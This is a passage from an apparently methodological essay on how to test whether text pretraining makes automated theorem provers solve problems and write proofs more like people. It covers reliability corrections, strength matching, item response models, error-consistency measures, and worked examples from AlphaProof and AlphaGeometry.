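| 32 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 128 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

The prover without text pretraining will usually be weaker, so with equal numbers of attempts it will tend to look less human even if text has no effect on which problems are hard. The inheritance view predicts the same result. Measuring both provers equally reliably removes this measurement error, but the comparison still needs an adjustment for overall strength.

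Mishra and colleagues estimated the reliability of people's ratings of how interesting problems are by splitting the raters in half and checking how well the halves agreed. One half's average ratings accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, a correlation of about 0.85. The best model accounted for 78% of the variation in the average ratings of all the raters. A model can exceed the split-half figure, which is often treated as a ceiling, because averages over half the raters are noisier than averages over all of them.

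The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If two halves correlate at r, the reliability of the whole is 2r/(1 + r). Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four and compared the groups' error rates. The correlation was 0.85 on AMC problems and 0.52 on HARP, so the formula gives reliabilities of about 0.92 and 0.68 for all eight models. Dividing the correlations with human difficulty by the square roots of these reliabilities raises them from 0.54 to 0.56 on AMC problems and from 0.35 to 0.43 on HARP. The gap between the two sets shrinks from 0.18 to 0.13, so a little over a quarter of it could be due to less reliable measurement of the models on HARP.

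Disagreement between two groups of different models isn't all noise, because a problem can be harder for some models than for others. Li and colleagues found that difficulty scores from 11 models in the Qwen family correlated with human ratings at 0.28, compared with 0.34 for all 35 models. They attribute the lower correlation to the small number of models, but Qwen models might also share peculiarities. To estimate the noise in one prover's scores, the halves should be two sets of attempts by the same network.

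### How many problems are enough

Even with perfect measurements, a small set of problems gives an uncertain correlation. The standard way to calculate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation r to Fisher's scale,

z = ½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

where log is the natural logarithm. On this scale the standard error is about 1/√(n − 3) for n problems, whatever the correlation. It is 0.19 for 30 problems, the size of AlphaGeometry's test set, and 0.05 for 488, the size of MiniF2F's validation and test sets together. (For rank correlations it is slightly larger.)

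An observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.73 on 30 problems, and 0.43 to 0.56 on the 488 problems in miniF2F. But those problems come from several competitions, so an experimenter would first have to rate their difficulty for people on a common scale.

Detecting a difference between two provers' correlations with people is harder than measuring one prover's correlation. A true correlation of 0.5 for the text-pretrained prover and 0.3 for the other would be a substantial difference. On Fisher's scale these are 0.55 and 0.31, a difference of 0.24. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 0.27 with 30 problems, which is larger than the difference itself, and 0.06 with 488 problems. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 275 problems, slightly more than the 258 Olympiad problems on which Hubert and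 colleagues tested AlphaProof.

In practice both provers attempt the same problems, so some of the error cancels out and fewer problems may be enough. Resampling takes this into account. A program draws a new set of problems at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and recalculates both correlations and the difference between them. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the difference depends on which problems were in the test. The program should also resample the training runs.

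## Making the comparison fair when one prover is stronger

Provers built on large language models now solve nearly every problem in the standard tests, while small provers solve far fewer. The table includes PutnamBench, a set of 672 formalised problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition in the United States and Canada whose median score is typically zero out of 120.

| Prover | MiniF2F test problems | PutnamBench |
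|---|---|---|
| NanoProof | 50.8% (16 attempts) | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 82.4% (32 attempts) | 7.1% (1,024 attempts) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 88.1% (32 attempts) | 13.0% (184 attempts) |
| AlphaProof | 99.6% (largest budget) | 56% |
| Seed-Prover | 99.6% | 87.9% (version 1.5) |
| Aleph Prover | Not reported | 100% |

Most of the PutnamBench figures come from *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026). The last row comes from Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026), which reports that Aleph completed the set in August 2026. Kripner and Straka say that NanoProof, their small prover, is not yet good enough for Putnam problems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam exam, and Seed-Prover 1.5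 solved 11. AxiomProver needed extra days for four of the problems.

These figures don't show how much of the gap comes from text, since the provers also differ in size, formal training and search. TacticZero, DeepHOL Zero and Minimo were tested on library theorems and textbook exercises, so there is no direct figure for provers without text pretraining either. GPT-f, the closest to a matched pair, had a gap of 11 percentage points. Even that gap is large enough to affect a comparison of difficulty profiles.

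Aleph solved every problem in PutnamBench, so it has no failures there to compare. A harder test would help only with the strong provers. AxiomProver leads a newer leaderboard of difficult formalisation problems, hosted by Lean, with 264 solved, but NanoProof would probably score close to zero on it.

### How strength changes a difficulty profile

Some problems are easy for people but need long formal proofs. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes a calculus problem from the 2025 Putnam in which a fact that people find simple took more than 60 lines of Lean. For another problem, the company's mathematicians could sketch the argument in a couple of paragraphs, but AxiomProver's formal proof was 2,054 lines long and took 518 minutes to generate.

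A weak prover will fail on some problems because they are long. A stronger one will solve more of these, so a larger share of its failures will be on problems that need an unusual idea, which people also find hard. The stronger prover will then look more human even if it reasons in the same way as the weak one.

Strength can also make a prover look less human. One of the 2025 problems was too hard for nearly all of Axiom's mathematicians. AxiomProver solved it in five hours, partly by a clumsy calculation that the company says no person would write. So we can't assume that a stronger prover will look either more or less human.

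Published scores show that a larger budget alone can change the profile in either direction. Requena and colleagues list results on FATE, a set of formal algebra problems at several levels of difficulty. With one attempt per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 25.3% of the problems at the easiest level and 0.4% at the next level. With up to 64 attempts, it proved 62.7% and 3.0%.

One can compare the levels by their odds of success, the share solved divided by the share unsolved. The odds on the easier level were 84 times those on the harder level with one attempt and 54 times with 64 attempts. For Kimina-Prover, another prover built on a language model, the same ratio rose from 23 to 28. These ratios depend on a handful of harder problems, so their exact values mean little.

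### What adjusting for strength leaves out

Adjusting for strength is difficult because text pretraining is one of the reasons a prover is stronger. Suppose a prover learns from human text to try a symmetrical substitution early, and this lets it solve many problems that people find easy. The same habit makes the prover both stronger and more humanlike. If an experimenter weakens it to match a prover without text pretraining, the adjustment may remove part of the effect they wanted to measure.

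The unadjusted comparison measures the total effect of text pretraining on the difficulty profile. The adjusted comparison measures only whether the profiles of two equally strong provers still differ. The inheritance view is about equally strong provers, so testing it requires the adjusted comparison. The unadjusted comparison is the right one for someone who only wants to know how text pretraining changes a prover in practice.

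The two can differ. In an invented example, a test has 100 problems that people find easy and 100 that they find hard. The odds ratio is a prover's odds of success on the easy problems divided by its odds on the hard ones.

| Prover (invented figures) | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-pretrained, full search budget | 90 | 30 | 21 |
| Without text pretraining | 40 | 20 | 2.7 |
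| Text-pretrained, reduced search budget | 50 | 10 | 9 |

With its full search budget, the text-pretrained prover has odds of success of 90/10 = 9 on the easy problems and 30/70 = 0.43 on the hard ones, an odds ratio of 21. Its successes follow human difficulty far more closely than the other prover's do, but it also solves twice as many problems. When the experimenter cuts its budget until it solves 60, the same number as the other prover, the odds ratio falls to 9, so the difference in strength explains only part of the apparent gap.

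The share of the gap that strength explains depends on the scale. It is about 40% on a logarithmic scale, the usual one for odds, and half in percentage points. After accounting for strength, the difference between one prover's solve rates on easy and hard problems falls from 60 points to 40, compared with 20 for the other prover. An experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the results.

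The remaining gap is also uncertain. The ratio of 9 to 2.7 is about 3.4, and if the two provers' results were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from 1.3 to 9. Even with 200 problems and a big difference, that interval only just excludes 1, the ratio that would mean no effect.

### Matching by search budget

Cutting the search budget is the cheapest way to match two provers because it requires no new training. But a budget can limit the number of separate attempts or the amount of work within each attempt, and these affect different problems. If a prover solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

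1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 16 attempts, a problem with p = 20% has a 97% chance of being solved, and one with p = 0.1% has a 1.6% chance. Going back to a single attempt lowers the chance by 77 percentage points on the easier problem and by less than two on the harder one. When Requena and colleagues had language models write whole proofs without feedback, extra attempts also helped with the easier theorems but almost never with the hardest. Letting a model revise its proof using Lean's error messages helped much more.

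Provers that perform equally well under one procedure may differ under another. In the same experiments, several language models each proved about 5% of 100 Putnam problems within 20 attempts without feedback. When they could revise their proofs up to 50 times, take notes and search Mathlib, the Claude models proved about three times as many as the Gemini models. An experimenter should therefore match two provers under the procedure used to produce the difficulty profiles.

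A small budget may also exaggerate the influence of human text and make a text-pretrained prover look more human than it does with its full budget, because the network's initial preferences among tactics matter most early in a search. The experimenter could instead give the weaker prover more search, but this doesn't always make it as strong as the other prover, and it didn't for earlier versions of AlphaProof's network.

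Adjusting the budget during a test causes a different problem, because the final score doesn't show the differences in spending. Logical Intelligence gave Aleph up to $100 per problem, then retried the unsolved ones with limits of $300 and $1,000, and finished the last few with up to $500 more. Aleph's final score was 100%, but the total cost ranged from $0.09 to $1,468.74 per problem. These costs are a useful measure of difficulty, and someone could use them to estimate what Aleph would have solved with a smaller budget.

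Numina-Lean-Agent also had different budgets for different problems on the 2025 Putnam exam. In a discussion among Lean users, Myers (2026) asked whether the system had set these budgets itself or people had chosen them, perhaps after seeing how it was doing. If people give more computation to problems on which a prover is struggling, they hide the difficulty the comparison needs to measure. Fixing one budget for all problems in advance is safer.

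### Matching by training checkpoint and model size

An experimenter can compare the finished prover without text pretraining to an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of the text-pretrained prover, chosen so that both solve the same number of problems. Both can then use the same search budget, but the text-pretrained prover will have had less reinforcement learning. On the acceleration view, differences due to text fade as training continues, so an early checkpoint might show a difference that would later disappear. Training the prover without text pretraining for longer avoids this problem, if it can catch up.

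Matching by size means training a smaller text-pretrained network. In Polu and Sutskever's GPT-f experiment, a smaller network pretrained on web pages happened to score within a percentage point of a larger one without pretraining, a difference smaller than the standard error. Comparing the two networks' difficulty profiles would require a list of the theorems each proved and ratings of how hard people find those theorems. A small network can have weaknesses, such as difficulty with long expressions, that could make it look less human for reasons unrelated to text.

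The method of weakening a prover matters even when the final score is the same. The next table continues the invented example with three ways to lower the text-pretrained prover's score to 60 problems.

| How the experimenter weakens the prover | Easy solved | Hard solved | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the odds of success by the same number on every problem | About 55 | About 5 | 21 |
| Cut the search budget | 50 | 10 | 9 |
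| Make half of its successes fail at random | 45 | 15 | 4.6 |

Real provers have failures similar to random ones. Requena and colleagues found that 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's came from bad imports, often of files from older versions of Lean and Mathlib. For the two Claude models, the figures were 1.1% and 0.4%. Such an error can spoil a proof of any problem, easy or hard, so it weakens the link between a prover's failures and how hard the problems are for humans.

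Matching by budget, by checkpoint and by size should therefore all give the same result. If the text-pretrained prover looks more human only after its budget is cut, the cut is a likely cause. Even if all three methods agree, the result is not conclusive, because budget cuts and early checkpoints could both exaggerate the influence of text. Another useful check is to strengthen the prover trained without human text, through more search, longer training or a larger network.

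Two provers that are equal on one test may be unequal on another. On a test of 200 problems, half of them easy, the prover with the reduced budget and the one without text pretraining each solve 60. If 150 of the problems were easy, the first would solve 80 and the second 70. The experimenter should match them on a separate set of problems with the same mix of difficulty as the test. Matching on the test itself could select a checkpoint that scored well by luck.

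### Item response models

Item response models adjust for strength by calculation, without weakening either prover. In the Rasch model, the logarithm of a solver's odds of success is its ability minus the problem's difficulty, θ − d. For two provers attempting the same problem, the difference is

(θ₁ − d) − (θ₂ − d) = θ₁ − θ₂.

In the Rasch model, a problem's difficulty cancels when two provers are compared on the same problem. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses this property to compare language models' answers to the same questions in different languages, assuming that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty. For provers, the Rasch model predicts that extra strength raises the log-odds by the same amount on every problem. In the invented example, the full-budget text-pretrained prover's advantage is 2.6 on easy problems and only 0.5 on hard ones, so under this model a difference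 in strength alone would not explain the uneven advantage.

That conclusion would be partly wrong. Under the Rasch model, weakening the prover would leave the odds ratio at 21 (first row of the previous table), but cutting its search budget reduced the ratio to 9. The calculation is reliable only if its assumption about how strength works is correct, which a matching experiment can test.

Educational testers have a standard method for finding problems that favour one group over another. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) defines differential item functioning as a systematic difference in success between people of equal ability who belong to different groups. To test a problem for it, an analyst fits the equation

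log-odds of success = a + bθ + cG,

where θ is the solver's ability and G is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. If c is clearly different from zero, the problem favours one group even after allowing for ability.

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applies this method to human learners and six leading chatbots. To study text pretraining, an experimenter could use provers with and without it as the two groups, then check how c varies with human difficulty. The inheritance view predicts that problems people find easy will favour the text-pretrained provers and those they find hard will favour the others.

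The main obstacle is that these models need many solvers. Five training runs of each kind give only ten. Saved checkpoints add more, but they are not independent of each other. With too little data, the estimates can become absurd. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, one exam question favoured stronger students over weaker ones by 76.6 in log-odds even after adjusting for ability, which would multiply the odds by about 10³³. Logistic regression gives figures like this when the predictors separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. A penalty on extreme estimates would prevent this.

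The solvers also need a range of abilities. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) explains that when simulated examinees are too similar, difficulty estimates become unreliable, especially for easy questions that nearly all of them get right. In one case, the typical error was 1.90 on questions whose difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. The paper also cites evidence that smaller language models sometimes match human difficulty better than larger ones, another sign that a stronger model is not necessarily more humanlike.

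### Keeping human and machine difficulty separate

Fitting one item response model to people and provers together assumes that a problem has the same difficulty for both, which is what the comparison is meant to test. *Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) found large differences between difficulties estimated from people and from neural networks. One question required the reader to infer that a girl unwrapping an object will discover what is inside. People found it easy, but it was one of the hardest for the networks.

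*Predicting Human Psychometric Properties Using Computational Language Models* (2022) has a better design for this purpose. It describes separate Rasch models for people, transformers (the kind of network behind today's language models), LSTMs (an older kind of network) and a random baseline. On questions about words like "all" and "some", the correlation with human difficulty was 0.61 for transformers, 0.03 for LSTMs and 0.12 for the baseline. On questions that needed knowledge of the world, LSTMs matched people better. A study of provers could use the same design, with a separate Rasch model for each kind of prover.

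More flexible item response models also estimate a problem's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates strong solvers from weak ones. These estimates may not carry over from contest papers to Lean. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared discrimination across translations of a set of school mathematics problems and found an average rank correlation of only 0.10 between languages. If translation between human languages changes discrimination that much, translation into Lean probably does too.

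### A separate slope for each kind of prover

Dividing problems into easy and hard wastes information when there is a difficulty rating for each one. A logistic model can use all the ratings:

log-odds of success = α − βh,

where h is the problem's difficulty for people. Each kind of prover gets its own α, which represents its overall strength, and its own slope β, which measures how quickly its chances fall as problems become harder for people. The inheritance view predicts a steeper slope for text-pretrained provers. If h is 0 for easy problems and 1 for hard ones, β is just the logarithm of the odds ratio. In the invented example it is 3.0 for the text-pretrained prover with its full budget, 2.2 with the reduced budget and 1.0 for the other prover.

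Unequal noise can make these slopes misleading. A prover's success on a problem also depends on things unrelated to human difficulty, such as whether Mathlib happens to contain a useful lemma. If these influences have a standard deviation of σ on the log-odds scale and the model leaves them out, the estimated slope is roughly

β / √(1 + 0.35σ²).

Suppose the true slope is 2 for both provers, but σ is 1 for the text-pretrained prover and 3 for the other. The estimated slopes will be about 1.7 and 1.0, and pretraining on text will appear to have made the text-pretrained prover more human.

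With repeated attempts at each problem, the experimenter can estimate σ for each prover and correct the slopes. The larger σ may itself be interesting, because if the prover without text pretraining has stable strengths and weaknesses that people don't share, human difficulty really does explain less of its behaviour. Both the corrected slopes and the values of σ are therefore worth reporting.

### Error consistency

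It is also possible to compare two solvers' results problem by problem. The simplest measure is the share of problems on which they agree, meaning that both succeed or both fail, but strong solvers agree often by chance. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adjust for this with a measure called error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

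If the solvers' success rates are p and q, the agreement expected by chance is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Two solvers that each succeed on 90% of problems would agree on 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, κ is 0.03/0.18, or 0.17. Two solvers that each succeed on 50% would agree on 50% by chance. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is 0.20/0.50, or 0.40. The second pair agrees less often, but its solvers have much more similar difficulty profiles.

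Geirhos and colleagues calculated κ for people and image-recognition networks that had sorted the same distorted pictures. In one comparison, κ averaged 0.33 between pairs of people but only 0.07 between people and a standard network called ResNet-50. It was 0.71 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. Similar training apparently led the two networks to make similar mistakes despite their different designs. The provers in a matched pair also share all their formal training, so the experimenter should compare κ between them with κ between two runs of the same kind of prover.

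Similar errors are necessary for concluding that two solvers use the same strategy, but they are not sufficient. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two sorting algorithms can return identical results by different methods.

### Why error consistency still needs matched provers

The chance correction does not entirely remove the effect of strength. In the invented example, the full-budget text-pretrained prover solves 60% of the problems and the other prover solves 30%. They must disagree on at least 30% of the problems, so κ can't exceed 0.44, even if the stronger prover solves everything the weaker one does. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that κ is always zero when exactly one solver is perfect. Aleph would therefore score zero against every imperfect solver on PutnamBench.

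If two solvers had equal success rates, and one copied a random share of its results from the other and got the rest independently, κ would equal that share. For example, copying 40% of the results would produce a κ of 0.40.

To compare a prover with people, an experimenter can count the easier half of the problems as successes for people and the harder half as failures. κ then equals the prover's solve rate on the easy problems minus its solve rate on the hard ones. In the invented example, κ with people is 0.60 for the text-pretrained prover with its full budget, 0.40 for the same prover with the reduced budget, and 0.20 for the other prover, so strength again accounts for half the gap. A prover that solves 30% of the problems still can't have a κ above 0.60, even if every problem it solves is an easy one.

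Measuring error consistency also requires many problems. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400, a 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000, with success rates around 75% and no higher than 90%. Neither MiniF2F nor PutnamBench is that large. When they reanalysed earlier comparisons between people and image networks, people were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the networks, but many of the differences between networks were too small to be reliable. Text pretraining might make a similarly small difference.

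### CAPA and the similarity of stronger models

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure for language models called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which accounts for which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was. CAPA uses the same formula as κ but redefines observed and expected agreement. Observed agreement is the probability that two models would choose the same option if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement assumes that each model gives the correct option the same probability on every question, equal to its average, and divides the rest equally among the wrong options.

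A prover either finds a proof or doesn't, so two provers can't give different wrong answers. With one recorded outcome per problem, CAPA therefore gives the same result as error consistency. CAPA's use of probabilities still helps, because solve rates over many attempts can serve as the probabilities. If two provers solve a problem at rates of 80% and 70%, their agreement on it is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.62. But a prover compared with a copy of itself would then score below 1 unless every solve rate were 0 or 100%. The experimenter should report these self-comparisons too, because otherwise a less predictable prover will look less similar to every other prover.

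Goel and colleagues used CAPA on 130 language models that had answered two large sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. The difficulty of the questions didn't seem to explain this, because similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest ones. If provers follow the same trend, two strong provers will resemble each other more than two weak ones, so it would be better to match a pair at several levels of strength, since a single level could give a misleading answer.

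Models can become more like each other without becoming more like people. Geirhos and colleagues examined whether image networks with higher accuracy on a standard test also had higher error consistency with people. More accurate networks were more consistent with people on silhouettes, less consistent on ordinary photographs, and no different on two other kinds of picture.

The trend Goel and colleagues found could fit either view of text pretraining. On the acceleration view, strong models converge because the problems demand the same methods. But all 130 models had learned from human text, much of it probably the same, so inherited habits could also explain why they make similar mistakes. Testing provers without text pretraining would help separate these explanations. It would support the acceleration view if, as both kinds of prover improved, they increasingly failed on the same problems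 when matched for strength, and if this overlap grew more than their shared formal training could explain.

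## Comparing the style of the proofs

Two provers can solve the same problems with different proofs. If text pretraining passes on human ways of reasoning, some of them may be visible in the finished proofs. But the reward, the tactics and the search also affect how a proof looks, sometimes in ways that look human.

### Surface habits and the mathematical route

A 2002 Putnam problem shows how misleading appearances can be. The problem is to prove that, for any five points on a sphere, some closed hemisphere (half the sphere, including its edge) contains at least four of them. The usual human proof is very short. A great circle through two of the points divides the sphere into two closed hemispheres, and at least two of the other three points must lie in the same one. That hemisphere also contains the two points on its edge, so it contains at least four.

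AlphaProof's proof, which Hubert and colleagues printed in a supplement, is the human proof in unfamiliar notation, though it looks bizarre beside it. It uses `and` as a variable name, and an early step shows, apparently for no purpose, that a matrix full of zeros has determinant zero. It then puts two of the points and a row of zeros into another matrix to show that some nonzero vector is perpendicular to both points. The rest splits into cases according to whether each of the other three points has a negative product with that vector. Geometrically, the vector fixes the plane of the great circle through the two points, and the signs show which side of the plane the other points are on.

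Variable names, comments, layout and the choice between equivalent commands are surface habits. A proof's mathematical route is the objects it introduces, the facts it relies on and how it divides up the problem. Text pretraining can pass on surface habits, because a network that predicts human code learns what people call their variables. We would therefore learn little from finding such habits in a prover, and their absence wouldn't show that it reasons unlike people. Developers can also deliberately remove these habits through training. During NanoProof's reinforcement learning, Kripner and Straka randomly renamed and reordered hypotheses in the proofs it learned from.

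### What to measure

| Feature | Possible measure | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tactics, or the longest branch of the proof | Formal language, reward, leftover steps |
| Mix of tactics | Share of each tactic | Rules for sampling tactics, strength of built-in tactics |
| Named lemmas | Overlap with the lemmas in human proofs | Tactics that find lemmas automatically |
| Intermediate claims | Number stated, and share that match a human proof's | Reward, training on written plans |
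| Order of steps | Whether the proof works forwards or backwards | Search method |
| Symmetry | Whether added objects treat interchangeable parts of the problem alike | Training data, selection of short proofs |
| Names and comments | Similarity to human usage | Later editing by people |

A proof's length depends heavily on the formal language. The de Bruijn factor is the size of a formal proof divided by the size of the informal text it came from. Polu and Sutskever put it at roughly 10 to 20 for Metamath but 1 to 3 for Lean. Even within Lean, counting tactics can mislead. People often merge several rewriting steps into one command, such as `rw [h1, h2, h3]`. NanoProof was trained on proofs in which these commands were split up, so it will tend to use three tactics where a person used one to make the same argument.

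One way to measure the distance between two mixes of tactics is to add up the absolute differences between their shares and halve the total. Suppose a person's proofs are 40% rewriting steps, 30% intermediate claims and 30% arithmetic tactics, and a prover's are 70%, 10% and 20%. The distance is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3, on a scale from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no tactics in common.

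The order of steps in a proof often reflects how the prover searched. In the limit proof that Aniva and colleagues discuss, for example, the written version gives δ near the start, but a prover can choose it later in the search. Lean users noticed that AlphaProof's proofs from the 2024 Olympiad often used `suffices`, a command meaning "it is enough to prove the following". One of them, Kevin Lacker, guessed that AlphaProof was working backwards from the goal and leaving the steps in the order it found them, whereas a person might rearrange them to read forwards.

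Symmetry needs an exact definition too. Some problems stay the same when we swap two of their labels, such as B and C in a triangle. A set of added points is symmetric if the same swap leaves it unchanged. The experimenter can then report the share of such problems on which a prover's additions are symmetric.

### A procedure for comparing proofs

The experimenter needs theorems that both provers in a matched pair have proved, since differences between proofs of different theorems might come from the theorems. This leaves out problems that only one prover can solve, where their methods may differ most. Theorems that a single tactic can prove are no use, because they leave no room for style. The most informative theorems have several known proofs, since both provers will find the same proof, whatever their training, if there is only one sensible one. When most people use one method and a few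 use another, the inheritance view predicts that the text-pretrained prover will use the popular method more often than the other prover.

Each theorem should have at least two human reference proofs by different people. With only one, a prover that took a different route that people also use would seem unlike a human. Because people write proofs differently, the average distance between human proofs also provides a baseline for judging how far the provers are from human style. Each prover should supply several proofs of each theorem, since the search might produce an unusual one by chance.

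Every proof, including the human ones, then needs cleaning with the same program. NanoProof's simplifier could do part of this. It tries deleting a tactic and applying one of the later tactics in its place, and keeps the shorter version if Lean accepts it. After each success it starts again, because removing one step can make another unnecessary. It stops when it can remove nothing more, so the result may not be the shortest possible proof. The experimenter can also delete comments, split merged commands and rename every variable by a fixed rule.

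Converting the proofs into Nazrin's atomic tactics would go further. Aniva and colleagues point out that when a person has chosen a tactic, it is often unclear whether it was the obvious choice or just the author's preference. Conversion removes much of the freedom to choose. But one call to a powerful tactic may expand into a long series of small steps that neither the person nor the network chose, so I would measure the proofs both before and after conversion.

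For each theorem, experts can then compare one proof from each prover, without knowing which prover wrote which, and choose the one a mathematician would be more likely to write. A fixed template should translate the proofs into ordinary language, because experts who see raw Lean may recognise a prover by its syntax. A language model would be a poor translator because it might make every proof sound human or repair an odd argument. The experts should also say which known proof each one resembles, because "human" is vague and they may simply prefer elegant proofs.

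If pretraining has no effect, raters will choose the text-pretrained prover's proof about half the time. With 100 theorems, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points, so a 60–40 split would be only just convincing. With 300 theorems, the standard error falls to 2.9 points, and the same split would be strong evidence of an effect.

A classifier, a program trained to tell human proofs from machine proofs, can process far more proofs than experts can read. The experimenter trains one classifier for each prover, using the same number of proofs each time, and tests it on theorems not used in training. A suitable score is the chance that the classifier rates a random machine proof as more machine-like than a random human proof. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

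This score may be useless on raw proofs, because a classifier could identify many of AlphaProof's proofs just by checking for a variable called `and`. The change in the score after cleaning matters more. Suppose the score starts at 0.99 for both provers, then falls to 0.60 for the text-pretrained prover and 0.80 for the other. Pretraining would then have affected more than names and layout. A second classifier, given only the length of each proof, would show whether the remaining difference is just a difference in length.

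### AlphaProof's 2024 proofs

The best-known complaints about machine style concern AlphaProof, which did have text pretraining. When Wieser (2024) announced its Olympiad proofs to other Lean users in *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, the mathematician Floris van Doorn called them "so incredibly ugly". The proof for Problem 2 begins by applying induction to the number 12, which it writes as `(10)+2`. The whole argument is in the base case, and the induction step is trivial because its goal is identical to its hypothesis. In another proof, van Doorn found `u<|@@↑(( (-a )))` where a person would write `u (-a)`. The published versions might seem more human because of their explanatory comments, which people added afterwards.

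Kim Morrison, a mathematician who works on Lean, thought the syntax of AlphaProof's proofs looked more like the product of self-play against Lean than of a language model that had read human proofs. AlphaProof had both influences. Google DeepMind (2024) described it as a pretrained language model combined with AlphaZero, the reinforcement learning method behind its chess and Go programs. The proofs suggest that many surface habits of human proof writing can disappear during long reinforcement learning, even when the training data still includes human proof steps.

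AlphaProof's reward helps explain why such oddities remain in its proofs. Each tactic loses one point, so the needless induction reduced the reward only slightly, and extra brackets and symbols inside a tactic didn't reduce it at all.

The mathematical approaches are more mixed. Despite its strange opening, the proof for Problem 2 depends on divisibility by ab + 1, as an official solution does. The proof for Problem 6 looks much less human. People usually start by proving general properties of the unknown function, such as that it never takes the same value twice, while AlphaProof seems to apply the given equation repeatedly and work through a long list of cases.

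A problem from the 2020 Olympiad shows how a tactic can hide the route. Four numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 add up to 1, and the task is to prove that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's proof has only two tactics. The first applies the weighted inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which gives aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d². This is a standard way for a person to begin. The second calls `nlinarith`, a tactic that multiplies known inequalities together and searches for a combination that proves the goal, with hints about cubes such as (a − b)³. A contestant would still have to find an argument for the remaining inequality, which `nlinarith` did for AlphaProof. Counting steps would make AlphaProof look very concise, but a person with the same tactic could have written almost the same proof.

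### Geometry without human text

AlphaGeometry was trained without human text or human proofs. Trinh and colleagues sent its solutions to the geometry problems from the 2000 and 2015 Olympiads to the coach of the US team, who recommended full marks. They also say that its proofs are harder to read than human proofs because it uses much lower-level tools than people do.

Full marks show that a proof is complete and that an expert can follow it, but they don't show that a person would have written it. At the 2024 Olympiad, for example, Google DeepMind's two systems earned all 28 points available for the four problems they solved, even though three of those solutions were ugly proofs by AlphaProof.

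AlphaGeometry's proofs are readable largely because of its environment. It reasons in a notation with a natural grammar, applies rules that people wrote, and deletes unnecessary points afterwards. A simple template then turns the result into English. Other programs prove geometry theorems by manipulating large polynomials in the coordinates of the points, which leaves no proof a person could read. AlphaGeometry's notation rules out this approach, as well as some methods that contestants often use, such as complex numbers. The absence of complex numbers from its proofs is therefore due to the notation, not to what its network learned.

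A routine procedure can produce what looks like insight. The translated version of a 2004 problem specified that one point was the midpoint of a side, but AlphaGeometry's proof showed that this wasn't necessary. A student who noticed this would deserve praise, but AlphaGeometry found it by routinely tracing the conclusion back to the premises used in the proof, which didn't include this one.

### The added points in AlphaGeometry2

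Chervonyi and colleagues report that their geometry experts, including Olympiad medallists, saw "superhuman creativity" in many of AlphaGeometry2's solutions. One example is Problem 4 from 2024, which relates an angle at I, the centre of triangle ABC's inscribed circle, to another angle. The angle at I involves the midpoints of two sides, which are rarely easy to use together with an incentre, so contestants would typically turn to trigonometry or complex numbers. AlphaGeometry2 instead added a point E on line BI such that angle AEB is a right angle. This creates pairs of similar triangles that link the two angles, and the symbolic engine could then complete the proof. The solution took less than 30 seconds and received all seven points.

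E is an elegant choice, but "superhuman" seems an overstatement. Since L is the midpoint of AB and angle AEB is a right angle, LE = LB. Angle LEB therefore equals angle LBE, which is half the angle at B, so LE is parallel to BC. E is therefore the point where the bisector from B meets KL, the line through the two midpoints. Olympiad students learn this configuration, so some of them might well have thought of adding E.

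Problem 3 from 2013 is a better candidate for an inhuman construction. The task is to prove that a triangle has a right angle, given a condition that is symmetric in its three corners. AlphaGeometry2 added only the midpoint D of the arc from A to C that passes through B. With the right angle at A, swapping B and C leaves the problem unchanged but moves D to the midpoint of the arc from A to B through C, so the construction is not symmetric. Chervonyi and colleagues call it highly unconventional. Arc midpoints are ordinary tools in Olympiad geometry, so the unusual part is using one without its mirror image. The reason may be that AlphaGeometry2 was trained on theorems from random diagrams, which mostly lack the symmetry that people favour.

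The strangest example is a shortlisted problem from 2009, for which Chervonyi and colleagues knew only of computational solutions or a proof by contradiction. AlphaGeometry2 added 13 points, nine of them centres of circles through three other points, and then solved the problem by chasing angles and ratios. Chervonyi and colleagues say most people would not construct these points. But AlphaGeometry2's engine lacks computational tools and advanced techniques such as inversion, so it may have needed many extra points to do what a person would do by other means.

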